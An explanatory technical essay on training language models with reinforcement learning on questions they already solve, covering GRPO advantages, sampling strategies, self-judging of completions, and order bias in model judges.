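# Training language models on questions they already answer correctly, using self-judgment and token-level entropy

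## Why a solved question stops teaching the model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is finished. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. After pretraining on a very large body of text, the model is called a base model. It continues text fluently but follows requests unreliably. Developers then train it further on requests and suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model.

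Much of the recent improvement in mathematical reasoning comes from further training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each question several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong against a known answer, and training makes the attempts that scored above the others more likely. Once the model gets a question right every time, all its attempts earn the same mark, so the question in effect drops out of training, even though some of the correct answers may be much better argued than others.

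The model itself might provide a finer ranking of its answers. One candidate signal is its choice when prompted to pick the better of two of its own answers. Another is the entropy of its next-token predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities were while it wrote. Either would have to replace the right-or-wrong mark, which is the same for every correct answer and so can't rank them.

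### Completions, groups and the correctness reward

Take the sum 381 − 706 − 602 + 383, an example from the arithmetic task that Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, use in their experiments. A completion is one full answer sampled from the model, reasoning included. Here it might pass through −325 and −927 and end on −544. A program reads off the final number and compares it with the known answer. The correctness reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The working earns nothing either way, so a completion that reached −544 through two slips that cancelled out would also get a 1. Trainers sample several completions for the same question, often eight, and these form a group. (Papers usually say "rollout" for a completion and "prompt" for a question.)

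The same marks serve to measure a model. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled completion is correct, and pass@8 the chance that at least one of eight is. To estimate either, an evaluator samples $n$ completions for a question, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible draws of $k$ completions that contain no correct one. The average over questions is the score, and for $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$. The two measures can lie far apart. On long chains of additions and subtractions, Hiss and colleagues measured 10.63% pass@1 and 51.50% pass@8 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. It fails most attempts, yet on about half of the sums it gets there at least once in eight tries. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model scored 67.83% and 93.25%, and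 the instruction-tuned model of the same family 84.32% and 93.71%. The extra training left pass@8 almost where it was and raised pass@1 by 16 points, so what it added on these problems was mostly reliability.

### A reward relative to the group

Most of the work on solved questions starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an answer should score, and then reward the model for beating the prediction. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ completions with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of completion $i$ is

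$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of a completion's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The size of the update scales with the size of the advantage.

If six of eight completions are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each correct completion gets an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433 \approx +0.58$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.75)/0.433 \approx -1.73$. With seven correct, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, so the single wrong completion is penalized more heavily. With eight correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, and all eight advantages are zero.

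The standard deviation is zero in that last case too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Some later variants drop the division. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't help, because the numerator is already zero. A group of eight wrong completions has the same problem.

The signal also weakens before it disappears. For a variant of GRPO without the division, *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) derives that the expected squared size of a question's contribution to the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the question. This value peaks at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 36% of the peak at $p = 0.9$ and about 4% at $p = 0.99$.

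The advantage then enters an objective that training tries to maximize. For each token it has the form

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and the clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in one round. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally a copy frozen before this stage of training. It discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to earn reward. Its weight $\beta$ is small, typically 0.001 in the 2026 experiments. When $A = 0$, the first term is zero for any $r$, leaving only the penalty. Some recent variants also omit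 the penalty, so in those a solved question contributes nothing.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports this with an experiment on 190 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. All 512 completions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced for each question had received the same reward. During training on this set, the average advantage vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The set includes both questions the model always solved and questions it never solved, but this matters little here because the advantage is zero in both cases. The KL penalty does not change a model that still equals its reference. It can only undo changes that came from elsewhere, so in an ordinary batch a solved question weakly resists the changes that other questions produce.

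Correct completions can still be useful training data after the correctness reward stops providing a signal. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given completions by raising the log-probability of their tokens, without comparing completions. It produces an update whenever the model assigns those tokens a probability below one, which is nearly always. When Hiss and colleagues applied SFT to chain sums that the base model had solved eight times out of eight, pass@1 on the full range of difficulty rose from 10.63% to 19.38%. On GSM8K, it rose only from 67.83% to 68.10% with the same method. A method that ranks correct completions therefore has to outperform SFT to show that the ranking itself helps.

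### "Solved" is an estimate

A model's true solve rate on a question can't be observed directly. Hiss and colleagues sample eight completions and count the question as solved if all eight are correct. A question with true solve rate $p$ passes this filter with probability $p^8$. That is 92% at $p = 0.99$, but still 43% at $p = 0.9$ and about 6% at $p = 0.7$. At the usual 95% level, eight correct out of eight rules out only solve rates below about 0.69, while 512 out of 512 rules out those below 0.994.

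Ellison and colleagues use a standard correction to estimate a solve rate from $k$ correct completions out of four. Their formula, $(k + \tfrac12)/(4+1)$, gives 0.9 instead of 1 for four out of four. The same correction gives 0.94 for eight out of eight, and at that rate a new group of eight would contain at least one mistake 37% of the time.

So ordinary GRPO can still get a training signal from "solved" questions if it samples new completions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes runs trained only on MATH questions that the model had solved in all eight attempts. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.91 to 33.57 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 36.13 to 42.99 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell from 21.30 to 20.80 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Training on questions with both right and wrong completions gave higher scores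 for all three models (38.08, 47.64 and 21.29), though the DeepSeek model's score was practically unchanged from before training.

The two gains are too large to come from zero advantages, so some of the fresh groups must have contained mistakes. It is harder to say how much the model learned from those mistakes. Baroian and Berger warn that the Qwen2.5-Math models can improve even under spurious rewards, which makes them a poor sole testbed, and the one model from outside that family did not improve. In runs that trained on a single solved question at a time, the average reward across ten such questions started between 0.70 and 0.88 and climbed to 0.99. If the starting values accurately reflect the solve rate, the eight-sample filter had let through some questions that the model did not always solve. Different sampling settings could also explain those values, so this evidence is only suggestive.

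Hiss and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by training on the stored completions that passed the filter. All of these are correct, so there are no new wrong answers to contrast with them.

### How common solved questions are

The share of solved questions depends on the model and the questions. In *Miner*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim to recover a training signal from "approximately 25% of otherwise wasted rollouts" by using groups in which every completion is correct. It is unclear whether this means 25% of all completions or 25% of the wasted ones. They also report that in one run, which trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, more than 65% of the questions in a batch were solved. These questions are largely multiple-choice, so a lucky guess also counts as correct, and the figure probably doesn't carry over to open-ended mathematics.

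Ellison and colleagues measured how many groups contained both right and wrong completions when training questions were drawn at random. In mathematics, only 45.8% did for a 1.7B model and 53.4% for a 4B model. On logic puzzles the figures were 37.2% and 42.8%. The remaining groups were either all right or all wrong. When the questions are hard, most of these are all wrong early in training, and solved questions accumulate later as the model improves. Jiang and colleagues expect the share of solved questions to keep growing as base models improve. That seems right for any fixed set of questions, though trainers can and do write harder ones.

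### The case for leaving them out

If a solved question contributes nothing, the natural response is to use the computation on other questions. Correctness remains the only standard, so there is no new signal that might be wrong, and every group in the update contains both successes and failures. DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, calls this dynamic sampling. The trainer generates a group of answers, discards it if all the rewards are the same, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups.

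The drawback is that the trainer has to sample a group of answers before it can tell that the group is useless. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this wasted sampling on two Qwen2.5-Math models and tested three methods, including its own, also called LEEPS, that choose questions before sampling any answers. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Score, 1.5B | Completions | Hours | Score, 7B | Completions | Hours |
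|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no selection | 37.04 | 573K | 6.8 | 45.19 | 369K | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.03 | 1,260K | 10.4 | 45.56 | 768K | 16.4 |
| MoPPS | 37.96 | 573K | 7.0 | 45.77 | 369K | 12.7 |
| DPS | 38.17 | 573K | 7.0 | 45.83 | 369K | 12.7 |
| LEEPS | 39.16 | 573K | 6.8 | 47.53 | 369K | 12.1 |

Dynamic sampling used more than twice as many completions as plain GRPO and scored 1.0 point higher on the smaller model and 0.4 higher on the larger. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 questions, so such small differences would be weak evidence alone. But Ellison and colleagues also found a small gain from dynamic sampling using Qwen3 models and three random seeds. Accuracy rose from 0.377 to 0.385 at 1.7B and from 0.481 to 0.487 at 4B.

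How much extra text a trainer must generate depends on how many groups have answers that are all correct or all wrong. If 65% of questions are solved, as in the medical run, the trainer must generate almost three groups for each one it keeps, even before discarding groups where every answer is wrong. Resampling the same question can take even more, since at a true solve rate of 0.99 it takes on average about thirteen groups of eight, or over a hundred completions, to get one mistake.

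Choosing questions in advance avoids most of this. MoPPS keeps a running estimate of each question's solve rate and favours the middle of the range. DPS models how the solve rate changes during training. LEEPS divides each batch between questions that recently gave mixed groups and questions whose status is uncertain, which it estimates from results on questions with similar internal representations in the model. Ellison and colleagues instead run a short trial training on 512 questions and compare solve rates before and after it, to favour questions that are moving from all-wrong groups to mixed ones. The trial and the two rounds of scoring used 14.7% as many completions as the main mathematics run. Accuracy rose to 0.395 and 0.497 on the two models, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 0.401 and 0.502.

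A sampler can rely too heavily on questions that were useful before. Liang and colleagues found that DPS kept its share of mixed groups high by returning to a narrow subset of the questions. Baroian and Berger stored questions with solve rates between 0.25 and 0.75 for reuse. Their method improved faster than the baseline early in training, but then it levelled off and the baseline caught up. They attribute the plateau to an overly aggressive reuse setting.

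The model may also forget how to answer questions it used to solve, because an objective restricted to mid-difficulty questions doesn't penalize it for getting worse at them. A sampler that keeps checking old questions would detect this, since a question the model starts getting wrong produces mixed groups again. LEEPS keeps solved questions among its uncertain ones for roughly this reason. But checking requires extra completions, most of which will be correct and carry no advantage.

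No filter uses the correct completions, even though the trainer has already generated and verified them. Jiang and colleagues object to DAPO's procedure for this reason. They keep the solved groups and use a reward computed from the model's own uncertainty in place of the missing advantage.

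## How one correct answer can be better than another

Hiss and colleagues give two example completions for 381 − 706 − 602 + 383. The shorter one lists three numbered steps. The longer one does the same three calculations but opens with a paragraph on the order of operations, which wrongly states that the question contains no additions or subtractions. This error doesn't affect the arithmetic or the reward.

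Most readers would prefer the shorter answer. Whether a model should learn from it is less obvious, because "better" can mean three things. An answer can be clearer, which makes it easier to follow. It can be sounder, with every step true and justified by the steps before it. Or it can be more robust, using a procedure that is more likely to work on harder questions too.

Two made-up completions show how a correct answer can come from either faulty or careful working. The first makes two errors that cancel out. It gets −335 instead of −325 for the first step, continues correctly to −937, and then writes −544 where −554 should follow. The second does each sum digit by digit and writes out every borrow.

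| Working for 381 − 706 − 602 + 383 | Clear? | Sound? | Robust on longer sums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short steps | yes | yes | fairly |
| Same steps after a false remark | less so | not entirely | about the same |
| Two slips that cancel | yes | no | no |
| Digit by digit, with every borrow | no | yes | plausibly the most |

The last column is a guess because robustness is hard to judge from easy questions, though it is what raises accuracy on questions the model still gets wrong. Suppose one procedure gets each operation right 99% of the time and another 97%, with independent errors. On a sum with three operations, they succeed 97% and 91% of the time, so both will often produce eight correct completions out of eight. With nine operations, the rates fall to 91% and 76%.

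The case for training on solved questions rests on four claims:

1. Correct completions for the same question differ in ways that matter.
2. Some score can detect the difference without new labels.
3. Training on the better completions changes a general procedure.
4. The change carries over to harder questions.

### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

There is good evidence that a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) compares final answers with human checks of the reasoning on 146 competition-type problems. The models got 117 final answers right, but the checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they found no sound reasoning behind any of the 13 correct answers.

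*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In a "miracle step", the working leads to x = −827, and the next line gives the correct value, x = 73, without justification. In a numerical coincidence, the required answer is only the sum m + n, and a wrong pair of values happens to have the same sum as the right pair (9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both make 29).

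How common the problem looks depends on what counts as a flaw. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts a solution as flawed if any step before the answer is invalid or unsupported. The longer completion of the chain sum fails by that standard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) instead sorts errors by their effect on the conclusion. It examines 24 completions with a correct answer and an error in the reasoning. Eight of the errors were in exploratory passages or were later repaired by the model, seven were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two completions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The sample is small, and in a pilot the raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

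These results are compatible, since one is a count of unsound solutions among correct answers and the other is a count of serious errors among flawed solutions. But neither result covers solved questions, where lucky answers should be much rarer. If a flawed method reaches the right answer half the time, it will do so in all eight attempts only 0.4% of the time. Errors that never affect the answer, such as the false remark about the order of operations, still get through the filter.

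Hiss and colleagues see an advantage in solved questions because they supply many good completions, while the few correct completions on hard questions may rest on unsound reasoning. Having many good completions also weakens the case for ranking them. If nearly all are sound, the remaining differences are in style and robustness, and differences in style are much easier to see than differences in robustness.

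### Detecting the difference without labels

Correct solutions to a question share the same final answer, so a useful score has to depend on the reasoning, which language models used as judges often fail to check. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests three judge models on worked solutions to mathematics exam questions. When the experimenters inserted a wrong number in the middle of a solution but left the final answer correct, the judges still accepted 92% to 98% of the solutions, the same rates as for the unedited ones. When the experimenters changed only the final number, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. Two of the judges accepted more solutions (25% and 54%) when the wrong value also appeared throughout the working, even though more of the reasoning was then wrong. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the final answer.

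Choosing the better of two completions is a different task from accepting or rejecting one, and a ranking can contain many mistakes and still be useful. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ranked answers by model size alone, assuming that the larger of two models from the same family had written the better one. This rule agreed with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, on 80.5% of pairs. Training on either set of preferences gave similar results, with average scores over 11 benchmarks of 63.4 for the size rule and 62.9 for GPT-4o.

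So a noisy ranking can be good enough to train on. But the size rule can't rank completions from a single model, and those probably differ less in quality than completions from two different models.

### Learning from a gap in quality

In supervised fine-tuning, the absolute quality of the completions matters. The delta learning hypothesis holds that when a model trains on pairs, the difference between a better and a worse completion can improve it, even if the better one is no better than what the model already writes. Pairs from a solved question fit this case because the model wrote both completions.

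Geng and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen completion relative to a rejected one. They paired answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers from a smaller 3B model in the same family on 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model to imitate its own answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. Training it to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's raised the score to 64.3, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. Which model's answers were preferred clearly mattered, although the gain was only 0.4 points.

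The gain was larger in a bigger experiment, where Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed model, was trained to prefer a 3B model's answers over a 1.5B model's. Its score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu preference data, which has answers from much stronger models and scores from GPT-4o, raised its score to 63.0.

DPO amplifies whatever separates the chosen completions from the rejected ones, useful or not. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. If a judge tends to pick tidy completions, the model may learn only to write tidily.

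Performance also improved as the gap in quality between the two answers grew, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Preferring a 72B model's answers over those of a 32B or 14B model made the Tülu model worse, even though the chosen answers were better on average. Geng and colleagues found that training had lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, and suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour. Training on two correct completions of an easy question could cause the same problem, because both are good and they are close in quality.

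A simplified mathematical version of the hypothesis shows another weakness. Here the models are linear classifiers, each represented by a vector, and a classifier's accuracy depends on its cosine similarity $\alpha$ to the correct vector. A student with similarity $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher ($\alpha_c$) over those of a worse teacher ($\alpha_r$). With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves with high probability if

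$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. In the second term, $e_0$ is the part of the student's vector perpendicular to the correct vector, and $e_\Delta$ is the difference between the corresponding parts of the teachers' vectors. Their inner product measures how much the training reinforces errors the student already has. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this term is usually small, and even two weak teachers can help a stronger student.

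A model that judges its own completions is in a worse position, because its errors as a judge may well be related to its errors as a solver. The useful signal also shrinks as the student improves, and at $\alpha_0 = 0.9$ only 19% of the gap remains. The formula applies to linear classifiers, so it can't predict whether self-ranking will work for a language model, but it does show what could go wrong.

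### Training on a single example

Training on very little data can change how a model answers other questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on copies of one question about the pressure of wind on a sail. The base model could already solve most of the question. It answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The reference answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

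Accuracy on the training question approached 100% within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to about 74%, close to the result of training on 1,209 questions. The model kept improving after it had learned the training question. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and a run on a different single question gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model surrounded its correct working on the sail question with unreadable multilingual text while its answers to test questions stayed normal, so clarity on the training question was evidently not driving the improvement.

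Wang and colleagues attribute this apparent learning from a solved question to a term in the training objective that rewarded varied output. Because of that term, the model still made occasional mistakes, which restored the training signal. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a group of eight correct completions contains a usable signal.

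Most of the gain could also have come from formatting. The base model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and as many as 40% ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving an answer at all. Wang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the model whenever a program could read its final answer, right or wrong.

| Training on the sail question | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
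|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Format reward | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Correctness reward | 72.8 | 35.0 |

The format reward alone recovered 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 1.5 points on average from the same question (35.6 to 37.1). A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, achieved much of the gain without training. Its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% when the prompt included the question and a worked answer, compared with 79.2% after training.

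Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Between steps 60 and 1,860, MATH500 accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0%, even though the share of boxed answers fell from 97.4% to 94.2%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount when a separate model checked for the correct answer anywhere in the response. The gain, about 20 more problems out of 500, is real but much smaller than the headline figure.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, got a similar jump from the same question without using its answer. Ten steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to be more confident in its next token raised its MATH500 score from 53.0% to 78.8%. They describe this as reshaping the model's output distribution rather than learning. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%, so the method seems to depend on abilities the model already has.

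Training could still improve the small base model in the chain-sum experiments a great deal just by making it use its better procedures more consistently, since its pass@8 is much higher than its pass@1. However, Gao and colleagues avoided solved questions because they expected such questions to provide little entropy to minimize.

### From easy questions to harder ones

In earlier work, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level STEM, using seven measures of difficulty. Models trained on easy questions often did well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. Easy questions could even be the better choice, since hard ones are more expensive to label and their labels contain more errors.

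The evidence is more mixed for models that have to write out mathematical solutions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Llemma-7b on easy problems, hard problems or both. They report that its solutions got worse when the difficulty changed between training and testing, in either direction, and that training on both was best overall. But on the hard problems alone, the model trained on easy problems did better than the one trained on both. They had more success with reward models, which score solutions instead of writing them. A reward model trained on easy problems could guide training on hard ones. Training on solved questions requires the solver itself to improve on harder questions, which is the less certain kind of transfer.

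*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. The transfer was broad, but it was across subjects rather than from solved questions to harder ones. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked even better, so the choice of questions may matter as much as their number.

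In the most direct test so far, Hiss and colleagues trained a model only on easier chain sums that it had solved, and their best ranking method roughly doubled first-attempt accuracy on long ones. Chain sums are a favourable case because longer ones need the same operation, only repeated more often and on larger numbers, even though the base model's solve rate falls from 93% with three terms of three digits to 7% with ten terms of ten digits. A harder word problem may need an idea that none of the easy ones contain, and executing familiar steps better won't supply it.

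## Asking the model to compare its own answers

To rank correct completions, a trainer needs a score for each one, and the model that wrote them can provide it. Hiss and colleagues give Qwen3-1.7B-Base two of its own completions for a question and prompt it to choose the better one. A model used this way is called a self-judge, and a larger model doing the same task, Qwen3-30B in these experiments, is called a strong judge.

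### From 28 choices to a ranking

Eight completions make 28 pairs, and the self-judge compares each pair once. A completion's score is its win rate, the share of its seven comparisons that it won:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

Here $n$ is the number of completions, and the bracket equals 1 when the judge chose completion $i$ over completion $j$. The judge could see all eight completions in a single call, but Hiss and colleagues expected a small model to judge a long list badly. Comparing pairs takes much more text, because their 2,302 solved GSM8K questions need 64,456 comparisons, each up to 1,024 tokens long.

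The judge is a base model, so its prompt is written as a document for it to continue. The prompt opens with criteria such as accuracy, logical order, efficiency and clarity. It then gives worked comparisons, one for chain sums and three for word problems. Each contains two solutions, a short analysis and a verdict. The last entry contains the real question and the two completions, and stops where the analysis should start. Including worked examples in a prompt is called few-shot prompting.

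The model writes its analysis by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. The software forces the output to end with the word "Judgment" and the number of a completion, so every comparison produces a winner, even if the model has no basis for choosing. Other systems allow a tie. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which picks the next action for an agent working in a computer terminal, also has the judge score both candidates and gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones.

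Much of what "better" means to the judge comes from the worked comparisons in the prompt. In the chain-sum example, the winner starts calculating at once and writes each result in mathematical notation, while the loser first lists its steps. In a word problem about cookies, the loser checks its result at the end, and the check is labelled unnecessary in the analysis. The criteria mention robustness, but none of the examples is decided by it. A habit of planning or checking might well help on a ten-term sum, but the judge learns from this prompt to mark it down.

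To see how inconsistent choices affect the win rate, suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D.

| Completion | Beats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 2/3 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 |
| C | A, D | 2/3 |
| D | none | 0 |

No ranking fits these six verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls such preferences non-transitive. A, B and C form a cycle, so they tie on win rate. If the verdict between A and C had gone the other way, the scores would have been 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Hiss and colleagues break ties at random when they pick a pair for DPO. Here D would be the rejected answer, and the one the model learned to prefer would be picked at random from the other three.

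Eight completions contain 56 groups of three, and a judge choosing at random between each pair would create a cycle in 14 of them on average. The top completion would still typically get five or six wins, and the bottom one or two. A wide spread of win rates is therefore not evidence that the judge detected any real difference between the completions. Cycles are also an imperfect sign of an unreliable judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but it also found that having a judge reason in writing before choosing produced more cycles, even though it made the choices more accurate.

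### Checking, scoring and comparing

Self-verification is a different task, in which the model decides whether its answer is right. A perfect verifier would give all eight completions of a solved question the same verdict.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, reduce this check to one number. When a solution $y$ to a question $x$ ends, they read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular next token $z$, chosen in advance from tokens that ordinary text never uses. The score is

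$$r_s = \beta_v \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy and $\beta_v$ is the weight of a KL penalty.

The formula comes from treating verification as a separate reinforcement learning problem, in which the model receives a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the truth and $z$ stands for the verdict "correct". In the known solution to such a problem, the reward equals the score above plus $\beta_v \log Z$, where $Z$ sums $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all possible next tokens, each multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta_v)$. The frozen model gives an unused token a probability below $e^{-20}$ at that point, so $Z$ is almost exactly 1 and the extra term is negligible. With a more common token, the term could be too large to ignore. For example, with $\beta_v = 0.1$, a token of probability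 $e^{-9}$ would add $e^{-9} \times e^{10} \approx 2.7$ to $Z$.

Without the extra term, the score should equal the correctness reward, and training reduces the squared difference between them. Reading the score requires generating at most one extra token, whereas ordinary self-verification requires a second round of generation. On a solved question, though, the target is 1 for every completion, so training pushes the eight scores closer together. Any remaining differences reflect doubt about correctness, and the method does not tie them to clarity or robustness.

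Scoring each answer alone has a similar limit when correctness is the standard. In one of its training setups, *V1* (2026) has a model rate a solution from 1 to 10 and rescales the rating to a value $v$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $1 - |v - y|$ if $v$ lies within 0.2 of $y$, and zero otherwise. The cut-off keeps the model from earning reward by always choosing a value near 0.5. Since every completion of a solved question is correct, the value that earns the most reward is 1 for all of them.

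A judge can also grade quality instead of correctness, but its grades may not match its comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen models judge six answers to each of 650 questions. Six different models wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard version. GPT-5-Chat's grades agreed with its pairwise choices 78% of the time on the easy version and 42% on the hard one. Ties probably explain part of the disagreement, since a judge using a coarse scale often gives similar answers the same grade.

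Rubric scoring grades every answer on the same list of stated criteria, whereas a pairwise judge can change its criteria from one pair to the next. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, the rate at which its verdicts changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. However, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent methods, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL, that go back to repeated comparisons because rubric scores could not reliably separate answers to the same question.

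### Order of presentation

A judge's choice can depend on which answer it reads first. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran each comparison in both orders and counted how often the preferred answer changed. The answer pairs came from JudgeBench and MT-Bench.

| Judge | Changed on JudgeBench | Changed on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
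| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

A judge that chose at random would also change its verdict on half of the pairs. The smallest model is the same size and from the same family as the self-judge in the chain-sum experiments, though it was trained further after pretraining. Across the four judges, the first verdict on JudgeBench matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs and 47% to 51% of the unstable ones. Given those ranges, the smallest model's overall accuracy is between 53% and 60%.

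The order of the answers affects the verdict more when they are close in quality. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, acting as judge, gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap on 12.6% of pairs when the answers came from different models and 38.8% when one model wrote both. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge they tested, the figures were 7.2% and 25.0%. For people they were 14.5% and 33.2%, but a different person judged each order, so those figures include ordinary disagreement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two models of clearly different strength, and swapping their order never changed the overall winner. Completions from a solved question all come from one model, so they resemble the pairs with the higher inconsistency rates.

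Order effects also account for most of the contradictions in the hard version. Feng and colleagues counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts per question (15 pairs in two orders) would have to change to fit some ranking, with ties allowed. Qwen3-4B's verdicts needed 6.1 changes on average. An average of 5.8 pairs had inconsistent verdicts, and each of these pairs needs at least one change, which leaves only about 0.3 changes for cycles like the one among A, B and C.

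Hiss and colleagues compare each pair once, in only one order, so their scores can't reveal this problem. If the software always shows the earlier-sampled completion first and the judge always picks the first one, the win rates will be 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. That is a complete ranking with no cycles, but it depends only on the order of sampling. Repeating each comparison with the order swapped would expose the problem, because the winner of every pair would change. This would take another 28 comparisons per question, and the trainer could then count each order-dependent verdict as half a win for each completion.

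Verdicts can be repeatable under greedy decoding and still depend on the order of the answers. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

A trainer also can't correct for position bias by subtracting a standard preference for the first answer, because the bias varies in direction and strength between models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that GPT-4o tended to favour the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when a judge picked the same position in both orders, it was the second position in 99.87% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 91% for GPT-4o-mini and 64% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

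Shaik and colleagues tried to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict would change, which could make some of the second comparisons unnecessary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.85 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.64 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where they are needed most.

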